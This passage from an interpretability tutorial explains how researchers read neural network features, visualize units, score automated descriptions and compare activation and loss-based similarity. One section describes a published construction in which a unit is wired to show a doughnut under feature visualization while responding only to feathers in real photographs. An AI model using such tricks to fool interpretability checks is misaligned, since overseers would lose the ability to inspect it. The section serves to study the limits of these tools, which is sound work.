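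Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of the illusion to the datasets. Each dataset's sentences occupy their own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different region in each dataset. They also looked for words that became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Between 23% and 30% of the word-neuron pairs they checked showed such a trend within a single dataset, but only 1.9% did in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some directions do have a consistent meaning, but finding them requires several datasets.

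### Top examples and similar inputs

A feature's top examples share a high value along one direction but can differ in every other respect, so the network often doesn't treat them as similar overall. Suppose three inputs have activation vectors a = (5, 4), b = (5, −4) and c = (4, 4), and the feature points along the first axis. The top two examples are a and b, which both activate the feature at 5, although they are 8 apart and have a cosine similarity of only 0.22. The input closest to a is c, at a distance of 1, but it is not in the top two because it activates the feature at only 4.

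*Feature Visualization* (Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, 2017) describes a unit in an image classifier that responded mostly to the texture of dog fur. The images that activated it included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The spoon is useful because it rules out "dogs" as the description, but it could lower the unit's result on a score that rewards similarity among the top images, like that of Klindt and colleagues.

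The top examples can also mislead when they really are near neighbours. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how similar the top sentences were to one another and how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours in activation space. These two sets of similarities overlapped more for directions where annotators had found a pattern, with an average score of 0.026 against 0.010 for the other directions. The researchers conclude that annotators were mainly noticing what a neighbourhood had in common, which need not be what the direction encodes. The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are very low on a scale from 0 to 1, so neighbourhoods may explain only part of the patterns.

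A direct way to find out why an unusual input activates a feature is to compare it with an ordinary one in only the respects that matter to that feature. Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, did this for neurons in the macaque brain that respond mainly to bodies but also to some objects. They showed monkeys 475 images of a computer-generated macaque in different poses. They then fitted a weight vector w for each recording site so that a · w predicted its response, where a is the image's activation vector in a trained image network. To compare an object with a body, they used a weighted cosine:

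s = (a₁⊙w) · (a₂⊙w) / (‖a₁⊙w‖ ‖a₂⊙w‖)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, so features with a weight of zero become zero in the product. In the invented example below, w is (1, 1, 0), and all three images produce a response of 3.

| Image | Elongated part | Rounded outline | Dark shading | Cosine with rake | Weighted cosine with rake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rake | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
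| Outstretched body | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Crouched body | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.64 | 0 |

Under the ordinary cosine, the crouched body is the better match because it shares the rake's dark shading, which doesn't affect this neuron. Under the weighted cosine, the better match is the outstretched body, which activates the neuron for the same reason as the rake. The final step highlights the pixels in both images that most affect the shared features. If the best match is poor, the highlighting is faint, so the researcher can tell that the comparison explains little.

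Lappe and colleagues trained their models only on body images, but the models' predictions for objects correlated significantly with the recorded responses at about 94% of sites in one brain region and 95% in the other. This suggests that bodies and objects activate the neurons partly through the same visual features. The highlighted parts of objects often resembled limbs, tails or torsos, and some stubby objects matched crouched bodies. Other objects activated a neuron strongly but shared no visible feature with any of its top body images. The researchers haven't yet tested the explanations by showing the monkeys only the highlighted parts.

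### Images made by gradient ascent

Dataset examples can't separate what activates a unit from what merely accompanies it. If every dog in the dataset stands on grass, the top examples for a grass unit and a dog unit might be the same. Feature visualization avoids the dataset by constructing an image x that activates the unit strongly. It looks for the x that maximizes

a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) penalizes unnatural images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search starts from random noise. At each step, the computer calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect this score and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it. This is gradient ascent.

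Without a penalty or other constraint, optimizing an image to activate a unit usually produces noise with fine repeating patterns, which *Feature Visualization* links to adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network). One remedy is to penalize differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image between steps, though this also removes genuine edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, which favours patterns that still activate the unit after these changes. A third is to search only among images that a separate generative model can produce. These images look the most realistic, but it is harder to tell which details come from the unit and which from the generative model.

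A two-pixel image shows how the penalty affects the result. If a(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ and the penalty is ½(x₁² + x₂²), the best image is (3, 1), which matches the unit's weights. Adding the smoothness penalty ½(x₁ − x₂)² changes the best image to about (2.33, 1.67), which has less contrast even though the unit is the same.

A single image may also show only one of the things that activate a unit. The first visualization of the fur unit had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The researchers then generated several images at once, adding a term to the objective that favored differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes and one curved upward, so the researchers revised the description to fur texture and checked it against dataset examples.

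### What people learn from these images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether synthetic images help people predict a unit's responses. Participants studied reference images for a unit in the image classifier Inception V1, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. With synthetic reference images, the ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

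A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking. Experts did no better than lay participants, and when people saw only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. The test seems fair because visualizations are meant to explain how the network handles ordinary images, though it somewhat favours photographs, since the test images are photographs from the same dataset.

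*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the task to 767 units in nine models and collected over 130,000 responses. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every model, with accuracy of about 80%. None of the newer or larger models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (Inception V1), which dates from 2014.

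These scores come from an easy version of the task, in which the test images were the most and least activating in the whole dataset. For two models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with less extreme test images and the same reference images. When the strongly activating test image came from the 99th percentile, and so still activated the unit more than about 99% of the dataset did, accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with synthetic ones. People had therefore learned to recognize little beyond the most strongly activating images. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top, so there is no sign that the extreme images reflect a distinct kind of behaviour.

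A unit that responds to dogs at full strength and to cats at half strength would look like a dog unit in a list of the inputs that activate it most. Sampling from the whole range of activations, for instance by dividing it into bands and showing a few inputs from each, would also show the response to cats. Reading more examples takes longer, which is partly why lists of top inputs remain common.

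### Visualizations that mislead

A network's designer can also make feature visualizations show almost anything. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and trained a classifier E to output 1 for natural images and 0 for images produced during visualization. They wired these into a new unit A, which is equivalent to

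A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. On a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During visualization, E is 0 and A equals D. The visualization therefore shows a doughnut, though the unit responds only to feathers in photographs. When the researchers did this to every unit in Inception V1's last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

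They also tested an unmodified network by comparing its activations for photographs of a class, such as cats, the synthetic image for that class, and photographs of other classes. Throughout the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for cat photographs were about as similar to those for photographs of other classes as to those for the synthetic cat image. The synthetic image activated the final cat unit through largely different processing from the cat photographs. The researchers conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images, and they recommend using it to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

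Geirhos and colleagues also prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing a unit's most and least activating inputs can't guarantee even a correct guess about whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Suppose a unit's activation rises from 0 to 1 as some quantity x goes from 0 to 1. One such unit might stay near 0 until x = 0.9, and another might be near 1 from x = 0.1 onwards. Both have the same most and least activating inputs, but at x = 0.5 one is near 0 and the other is near 1. This is a worst-case result, and trained units may be more regular. But the same reasoning applies to a list of top-activating inputs, which is another reason to look at moderate activations.

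### Descriptions written by language models

An SAE can have a million latents, too many for people to inspect, so language models now write most of the descriptions. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method for neurons in 2023. One language model writes a description of the feature based on examples that activate it. A second model, given only the description, predicts how strongly the feature will activate on new text. In the version used by *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), the second model gives each piece of text a number from 0 to 10, and the description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual activations. *LINE* (2026) applies the same idea to vision models, using predictions from a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text.

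A single correlation can't show which way a description fails. Suppose the description is "dogs" and four of the eight test texts are about dogs. The second model predicts 10 for those four and 0 for the others. If the latent activates at 10 on three of the dog texts and on nothing else, the correlation is 0.77. It is also 0.77 if the latent activates at 10 on all four dog texts and on one text about cats. The precision is 1 and the sensitivity 0.75 in the first case, while the precision is 0.8 and the sensitivity 1 in the second.

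According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, most of the variance in the scores comes from choices in the scoring pipeline rather than the features, so scores from studies with different pipelines aren't directly comparable.

Predicting when a feature activates does not tell us what it does to the output. *ADAG* (2026) therefore gives each group of neurons two descriptions, one of the input words that activate it and one of the output words it promotes or suppresses. The two could differ completely. For example, a group might activate on the word "Paris" and promote the names of French foods. *ADAG* scores the output descriptions by having a language model predict a number from −10 to 10 for each possible continuation of a prompt.

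### Testing the sensitivity of latents

Sensitivity is harder to measure than precision because the researcher has to find inputs that should activate the latent but might not. If the researcher starts from a written description, a failure could mean that the latent is unreliable or that the description is wrong. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid descriptions. For each latent, they collect 15 short passages that activate it and ask a language model to write ten new ones like them. The sensitivity score is the share of the new passages that activate the latent. In early trials, adding an automated description to the request made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the descriptions were sometimes too general.

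The researchers applied this to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Most latents did well, but among 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretability, 82 (about 6%) activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 activated on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the passages were at fault, people compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent with that latent's original examples. They judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the latent, so the latents were failing to activate on text that should have activated them.

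Larger SAEs had lower sensitivity. The average was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million, and the trend held across seven SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption is one likely cause, because a larger dictionary has more specific latents that can activate in place of a general one. If a latent for harmful requests has low sensitivity, studying it shows how the model handles some harmful requests, but a researcher who has read only its top examples won't know which requests it misses.

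Tian and colleagues could test only latents that activated at least 15 times in two million tokens (words or parts of words) and that still activated on shortened passages. These filters removed 79% of the latents in the million-latent SAEs and 51% in the smallest. The 6% figure therefore applies only to fairly common latents that activate without much context, and the sensitivity of the rest is unknown.

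## Mapping which inputs a network treats as similar

Researchers can map which inputs a network treats as similar without first choosing a direction to study. Most methods compare activations. Others change the network's weights slightly and look for inputs whose losses (measures of how wrong the network's output is) rise and fall together.

### Choosing a layer and a measure

Every layer has its own similarity matrix, and adjacent layers can differ sharply. *Isotropy Cliffs* (2026) reports that clusters of activations in the language model Qwen3-8B abruptly began to match the model's answers between layers 23 and 24. A researcher who studied only layer 23 would have missed this grouping. Language models also produce a separate vector for each token, so the researcher must choose what to compare, such as the last token's vector or the average over the whole text.

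The choice of measure can change which input counts as nearest. In this invented example, the input of interest has the activation vector (3, 0), and each measure selects a different neighbour.

| Input | Activation vector | Inner product | Cosine | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (6, 6) | 18 | 0.71 | 6.71 |
| B | (1, 0) | 3 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| C | (3, 1) | 9 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The inner product ranks A first because A's vector is long. The cosine ignores length and ranks B first because B points in exactly the right direction. Distance ranks C first. If researchers first rescale every vector to length 1, all three measures give the same ranking, because the squared distance is then 2 minus twice the cosine.

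### Offsets and large units

A single unit with large values can determine the cosine almost completely. Suppose we add a third unit to the layer with a colour unit and a shape unit. In one version, the new unit outputs 20 for every input. In another, it outputs 20 for the large inputs, which are the red circle and the blue square, and −20 for the small ones. The table gives the cosine between the red circle and each other input.

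| Layer | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour and shape only | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| With a constant unit | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| With a size unit | −0.995 | −0.995 | 0.990 |
| With a size unit, standardized | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The constant unit makes all the inputs look nearly identical, although it carries no information about them. Centring solves this by subtracting each unit's mean over all the inputs, which turns the constant 20 into 0 and restores the cosines in the first row. According to *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), language model activations also share a large common offset, so the cosine between any two is high unless researchers centre them first.

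*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares models instead of inputs. The researchers trained 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base to have different traits and measured how training had shifted each version's average activations. All 276 pairwise cosines between these shifts were positive, largely because fine-tuning had moved every version in a common direction. After the researchers removed that direction, traits they expected to be opposites, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed than random pairs.

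Centring doesn't help with the size unit, because its mean is already zero. Standardizing helps because it also divides each unit's values by their standard deviation. Colour, shape and size then count equally, and every pair of inputs is equally similar. But standardizing also gives full weight to units that barely vary and may encode mostly noise.

The network's behaviour doesn't determine which scale is correct. If a unit uses the ReLU function, multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 20 and dividing its outgoing weights by 20 leaves every output unchanged but alters the cosines. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the share of units that are either active for both inputs or inactive for both. However, this measure treats activations of 0.01 and 50 as the same.

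### Neighbour lists and clusters

The simplest way to read a similarity matrix is to list each input's k nearest neighbours. However, each list always has k entries, even for an outlier with no close neighbours. Nearest neighbours also aren't always mutual. Among points at 0, 2 and 3 on a line, the nearest to 0 is 2, but the nearest to 2 is 3.

Clustering methods divide the inputs into groups instead. K-means looks for k groups in which every input lies close to its group's mean. *Provenance Networks* (2025) applied it to a network's activations for 5,842 images of the handwritten digit 4 and displayed the four training images closest to each group's centre, which showed different styles of writing the digit. K-means returns k groups whether or not the data contain any real ones, so finding groups is not evidence that the network sorts its inputs into distinct types.

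*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* uses a method that groups activations into regions in a single pass, so it can handle millions or billions of them. An activation joins an existing region if it is close enough to the activation that started it, and otherwise starts a new one. The number of regions in such a scheme can depend on the order of the data. With a distance threshold of 1 and points at 0, 0.8 and 1.6, starting at 0 gives two regions, but starting at 0.8 gives one.

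### Maps in two dimensions

Researchers often draw the inputs as points on a flat map, with similar inputs close together. Some distortion is usually unavoidable. With a standardized size unit, for example, the four coloured shapes are all the same distance apart, but at most three points on a plane can be equally far from each other. If the map places the four shapes at the corners of a square, the diagonals are 41% longer than the sides, so the two diagonal pairs look less similar than the others.

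The two standard methods, t-SNE and UMAP, give priority to near neighbours. For each pair of inputs i and j, t-SNE first turns the distance d_ij in activation space into a probability that i would pick j as a neighbour:

p(j | i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

The sum runs over all inputs k other than i. The width σ_i is small where points are crowded and large where they are sparse, which gives every point roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The method averages the probabilities for the two directions to get p_ij. It then defines a similar quantity q_ij on the map, proportional to 1 / (1 + squared map distance), and moves the points to minimize

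Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

Putting close neighbours far apart on the map adds a lot to this sum, while putting distant inputs close together adds little. The map therefore keeps most neighbourhoods intact, but the gaps between clusters may not reflect the true distances. The apparent size of a cluster is also unreliable, because the adjustable widths make tight and loose clusters look about equally spread out. UMAP builds a graph of nearest neighbours, pulls connected points together and pushes others apart, so its maps have similar strengths and weaknesses.

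One safeguard is to use maps only as illustrations. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) drew a UMAP of 780,000 points, but they found their clusters in the original high-dimensional data and based no claims on the map alone.

### Maps of inputs and maps of features

Researchers draw maps of inputs and maps of features with the same software, and the two are easy to confuse. On a map of inputs, each point is one input, such as a photograph, represented by its row of the activation table H. On a map of features, each point is a direction, such as an SAE latent, and points are close if their directions are similar. For the original colour and shape layer, the map of inputs has four points and the map of features has two.

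Features that are close together on a map don't necessarily activate on the same inputs. The separate latents for letters and digits in base64 text could have similar directions, even though no character is both a letter and a digit. A dog latent and a grass latent could have perpendicular directions but activate on many of the same photographs. A map of features therefore doesn't show which photographs the network treats as similar.

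### Gradients and influence functions

The similarity of two activation vectors at one layer doesn't take into account what the later layers do with them. An alternative is to ask whether the same changes to the weights affect the network's performance on both inputs. The gradient ∇ℓ(z) lists how fast the loss on input z rises as each weight increases. A small training step on z with learning rate η changes the loss on another input z′ by about

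−η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

Learning from one input improves performance on the other if the inner product is positive and worsens it if the inner product is negative.

For the weights of a classifier's last layer, the connection with activations is exact:

∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′) = (e · e′)(h · h′)

Here h and h′ are the activation vectors that enter the last layer, and e and e′ are the errors. The error for an input is a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, minus the network's predicted probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same product for tokens in a language model, as an approximation that takes little compute.

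Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "cat" and 0.5 to "dog" for both a cat photograph and a dog photograph. The errors are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and their inner product is −0.5. If the activation vectors are identical with an inner product of 4, the gradients' inner product is −0.5 × 4 = −2. Training on one photograph would therefore make the network worse at classifying the other, even though their activations are identical.

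Influence functions extend this idea by estimating what would happen if the network finished training again with slightly more weight on z. The loss on z′ would change at the rate

−∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ C⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

C is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. Weights move further along directions where the curvature is low. If the two gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), their inner product is 0, and a single gradient step on z would barely change the loss on z′. But if the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, the formula gives −(0.1 − 10) = 9.9, so extra weight on z would raise the loss on z′ considerably.

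In a neural network, many directions have no curvature, so the curvature matrix C has no inverse. C is also too large to compute exactly for a big model. Researchers can add a constant to the curvature and approximate the Hessian with smaller, structured blocks, as EK-FAC does. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid the Hessian by sampling many slightly different versions of the network and measuring how the losses on two inputs vary together.

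### The loss kernel

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, use the same idea to define a similarity between any two inputs, whether or not the network saw them in training. They start from the fact that many weight settings produce the same behaviour or the same loss, so the exact values that training happened to reach are partly arbitrary. They therefore study the whole region of low-loss settings around the trained weights w*. Instead of giving this region a sharp edge, they use a probe distribution that makes some settings more probable than others:

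p(w) ∝ exp(−βL(w)) × exp(−(γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

L(w) is the total training loss. The first factor favours weights with a low loss, more strongly when β is larger. The second favours weights near w*, and a larger γ keeps them closer. In directions where the loss is flat, each weight varies around its trained value with a standard deviation of 1/√γ, which is about 0.016 in the main ImageNet experiment, where γ is 4,000.

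The loss kernel is the covariance of two inputs' losses when w varies according to this distribution:

K_loss(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)]

The subscript distinguishes it from the activation similarity matrix K. A positive value means that weight changes that raise the loss on z tend to raise it on z′ as well. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation

R(z, z′) = K_loss(z, z′) / √(K_loss(z, z) K_loss(z′, z′))

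which lies between −1 and 1. In this invented example, the losses on three inputs come from four samples of the weights:

| Input | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The deviations of A from its mean are 0.2, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.2, and those of B are half as large. Multiplying them pair by pair, adding the products and dividing by 3 (one less than the number of samples) gives a covariance of 0.027. The variances are 0.053 and 0.013, so the correlation is 1. B's loss varies less than A's, but the same weight changes affect both. For A and C the products sum to 0, so the covariance and correlation are both 0.

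To draw real samples, the researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary training with a pull towards w* and added noise. Each step has the form

w_new = w − (ε/2)[β(n/m) Σ ∇ℓ(z; w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε ξ

The sum runs over a random batch of m of the n training inputs, ε is the step size, and ξ is random noise with a variance of 1 for each weight. The gradient term keeps the loss low, the γ term keeps the weights near w*, and the noise keeps them moving around that region instead of settling at one point. Several independent chains start from w*. The researchers discard the first steps of each chain, record the loss on every input of interest at each later step, and compute the covariances from these losses.

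The loss kernel is closely related to influence functions. If the weights vary so little that each input's loss is nearly linear in them and the total loss is nearly quadratic, then

K_loss(z, z′) ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βC + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′)

where I is the identity matrix. Apart from the sign and the scaling by β, this is an influence function with a constant added to the curvature. Sampling also captures effects that the approximation leaves out, because the losses come from the real network at each setting.

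### Modular addition and division

In their first experiment, Adam and colleagues tested a case where they could predict the result. If the losses on two tasks depend on separate sets of weights, the total loss is a sum of one term for each set. The probe distribution is then a product of two distributions, so the two sets of weights vary independently, and the covariance between an input from one task and an input from the other must be zero.

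The researchers trained a two-layer transformer to add and divide modulo 97, giving each task its own set of tokens to encourage separate mechanisms. Once the model reached perfect training accuracy, they used 30 SGLD chains to estimate the kernel for 10,000 inputs, half from each task. Covariances between inputs from different tasks were concentrated around zero, while those between inputs from the same task were much larger. A UMAP based on the distance 1 − R had a cluster for each task and a small third cluster for division problems with a numerator of zero, where the answer is always zero.

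The kernel therefore recovered a difference that the researchers had built in and one special case that they had not labelled. But the test was fairly easy, because the separate tokens guaranteed that the tasks used different input weights. A covariance of zero also doesn't establish that two mechanisms are separate. If one loss varies with a weight's deviation u and another with u², their covariance is zero when positive and negative deviations of the same size are equally likely, even though both losses depend on that weight. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the model uses separate mechanisms for the two tasks.

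### Images and the WordNet hierarchy

The second experiment used the image classifier Inception-v1 and 10,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set. The training labels are 1,000 separate classes, but each class also has a place in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. A fox terrier, for example, is a kind of dog, which is a kind of mammal. If the network treats related classes alike, an image's nearest neighbours under R should often come from nearby branches of this hierarchy.

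The researchers took the 30 nearest neighbours of each image and computed a score called lift. This is the probability that an image and its neighbour share a category at a given level of the hierarchy, divided by the probability for images in general. If 30% of a dog image's neighbours are dogs and 10% of all images are, the lift is 3. Lift was above 1, highest at intermediate levels, and greater for images with more specific labels. On a UMAP, animals were separate from man-made things, with fruit and vegetables between them, and dogs, primates, birds and insects had their own regions.

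Maps from earlier in training had less structure, and the untrained network's map had almost none. Animals and things had begun to separate by step 710, dogs formed a cluster by step 1,388, and the arrangement was complete by step 5,298.

Noise in the last layer's weights could raise or lower the losses of images with the same label together, even if the network has not learned those labels. Adam and colleagues could recover every image's label from ten SGLD steps on an untrained model. The formula for last-layer gradients may explain this. An untrained classifier with 1,000 classes gives each a probability of about 0.001, so e · e′ is about 0.999 for two images with the same label and −0.001 for two with different labels. The researchers therefore excluded pairs with the same label when they looked for neighbours, so the lift can't come simply from images in the same class.

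The result is good evidence that the network treats related classes in related ways. It is weaker evidence that the loss kernel is better than simpler methods, because Adam and colleagues did not run the same test on activations, which might also match WordNet well. They describe the relationship between loss-kernel similarity and activation similarity as an open question.

### Cost and settings

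Computing the ImageNet kernel took three hours on four A100 GPUs. With 15 chains of 500 samples each, the network had to process each of the 10,000 images 7,500 times, whereas comparing activations requires processing each image once.

The results also depend on how far the weights are allowed to vary. When γ was low, so that the weights could move further, an image's neighbours tended to share its colours. As γ rose, colour mattered less and agreement with WordNet became much stronger. The kernel changed little for γ between 900 and 1,500, so the WordNet result requires a fairly high γ but not an exact value. A researcher who used a γ of 100 would get a different account of which images are alike. Neither account is wrong, since one describes the effects of larger changes to the network and the other the effects of smaller ones.

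Adam and colleagues caution that the kernel measures correlation, not causation, and recommend using it to find hypotheses to test by intervening on the network. A high correlation means that the same random changes tend to affect two inputs, but it doesn't show which weights are responsible or that the network runs the same computation on both.

Retraining experiments offer some causal support for the underlying covariances. Kreer and colleagues retrained a small image classifier on many random subsets of its data, and the covariances predicted the resulting losses about as well as EK-FAC and better than plain gradient similarity. On the language model Pythia-14M, the covariances did worse than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling from language models. The covariances can therefore predict the effects of changing the training data, but predicting those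 effects does not locate a mechanism inside the network.

### Activation similarity against weight similarity

Later comparisons have used gradients instead of the loss kernel, and in most of them activations were a poor substitute for gradients. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared the cosine between sentence embeddings with the cosine between the sentences' gradients in Llama 2-7B for 500 pairs of sentences. The two were poorly correlated, so sentences with similar meanings did not necessarily change the model in similar ways.

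Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 ways to score how relevant one document is to another. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model's embeddings, or word overlap. They fine-tuned seven language models on five datasets each and compared the methods on 1,000 documents for every combination. For all seven models, the gradient methods mostly arranged the documents similarly, as did the two embedding models, but agreement across the four groups was low.

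Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Only pairs of methods from the same group consistently exceeded 0.75, and no pair that combined a gradient method with one based on internal states exceeded 0.65. Researchers therefore can't rely on nearest neighbours in activation space to find examples that affect the weights in similar ways, even though these neighbours take far less computation to find.

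For one maths problem, the gradient neighbours broke their solutions into subproblems, as the original did, while the neighbours from the model's last hidden state did not. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) found a similar pattern when it decomposed training gradients into 500 recurring directions. The clearest directions corresponded to kinds of task, such as simple arithmetic, grammar editing and yes/no classification, rather than topics such as science or history. However, only 5 of the 500 scored above 0.5 for coherence, and 457 scored below 0.1, so this description fits only a small share of the directions.

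The evidence is limited. Schoenegger and Roth studied only models with at most 8 billion parameters. Both their study and *GradientSpace* computed gradients only for LoRA weights, a small set of added weights that developers can train while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Gradients for all the weights might agree better with activations. The 12 methods did not include the loss kernel, so its relationship to activation similarity remains largely untested.

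### What a cluster proves

A cluster shows that the network treats a group of inputs alike under one measure, at one layer or for one range of weight changes, but it doesn't show which property makes them alike. If 50 photographs of terriers on grass form a cluster, the reason could be the breed, the texture of the fur, the grass, or several of these together. The similarity scores aren't enough to identify the reason, because different sets of shared features can produce the same score. For example, if the feature directions are perpendicular and have length 1, two inputs that share one feature at strength 2 have an inner product of 4, and so do two inputs that share four features at strength 1.

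The common property may not be visible in the inputs. Adam and colleagues trained Inception-v1 on a version of ImageNet with 1,000 incorrectly labelled images. These images formed their own cluster under the loss kernel, and their losses varied about twice as much as those of normal images. Their common property was apparently that the network had to memorize their labels. Someone who looked only at the photographs might have convinced themselves that they had found a visual pattern.

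Schoenegger and Roth report a similar case in language models. Under three of their methods, including one based on gradients and one on internal states, some neighbourhoods contained both refusals of unsafe requests and statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, although the topics are unrelated. They suggest that the methods group examples by the behaviour each example teaches, and that both kinds teach something other than solving a task.

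Gordon and colleagues found clusters that are easier to name. For each token in its context, they measured how random changes in each attention head of Pythia-14M varied together with the model's loss on that token. This gave every token a vector with one entry per head. They then connected each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups with low conductance, which is the fraction of a group's connections that lead outside it.

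This produced 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for emphasis fell into different clusters, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared a cluster when they followed a subject. The grouping therefore depends on a token's role as well as its identity. The clusters remained coherent when the researchers recomputed the vectors with larger Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

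The names are still interpretations, written by a language model after the clustering and reviewed by the researchers. In most of 30 randomly sampled clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens, but several descriptions could fit the same tokens. As a further check, Gordon and colleagues searched SAEs trained on a larger model, Pythia-70M, for latents that activated unusually strongly on each cluster. They found a match for 259 of the 510 clusters.

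They warn against reading too much into this figure, because their method puts each token in exactly one cluster while several latents usually activate on it at once. A comma in a list of email addresses might belong with other commas or with other parts of email addresses, but the method can put it in only one of those clusters. Identifying the property behind a cluster requires more evidence, such as tests on new inputs that have the suspected property but differ in other ways.

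## Comparing two networks by their similarity matrices

K has one row and one column per input, however many units the network has, so researchers can compare two networks without matching their units. They can even compare an image model with a language model by giving one a set of photographs and the other the captions for those photographs.

In the running example, let network A be the layer with a colour unit and a shape unit, and let network B be the variant whose shape unit responds with 3 and −3.

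### Representational similarity analysis

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in neuroscience in 2008. To compare two systems, a researcher gives both the same n inputs and records their responses. For each system, the researcher computes a dissimilarity for every pair of inputs, such as the distance between their activation vectors. These values form a symmetric matrix with zeros on the diagonal, so the researcher needs only the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal. The researcher then lists these entries in the same order for both systems and correlates the two lists.

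| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red circle, red square | 2 | 6 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 2 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2.83 | 6.32 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2.83 | 6.32 |
| Red square, blue square | 2 | 2 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 2 | 6 |

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns is 0.56. The rank (Spearman) correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, is 0.87. Each input appears in n − 1 pairs, so the entries aren't independent, and the usual significance tests for correlations don't apply. Researchers can instead shuffle the inputs of one system many times and count how often the shuffled correlation is at least as high as the real one.

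The score also depends on the choice of dissimilarity. A common alternative to distance is 1 minus the correlation between two activation vectors across units. This measure depends on the axes. It is undefined for the red circle in network A, because the two values in its activation vector, (1, 1), are the same. If the axes turn by 45 degrees, the vector becomes (1.41, 0), whose values differ, so the circle no longer has this problem.

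### Centred kernel alignment

Linear CKA compares the similarity matrices themselves. The researcher first centres both tables of activations, then computes K_a and K_b from them. The score is

CKA = tr(K_a K_b) / √(tr(K_a²) tr(K_b²))

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Because both matrices are symmetric, tr(K_a K_b) equals the sum of the products of their matching entries. CKA is therefore the cosine between the two matrices when each is treated as one long vector.

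Network A's matrix has 2 or −2 in eight places and 0 in the rest, so tr(K_a²) = 8 × 4 = 32. Network B's has 10 or −10 in the same eight places and 8 or −8 in the other eight, so tr(K_b²) = 800 + 512 = 1,312. The products of matching entries add up to 8 × 20 = 160, so CKA is 160 / √(32 × 1,312) = 0.78.

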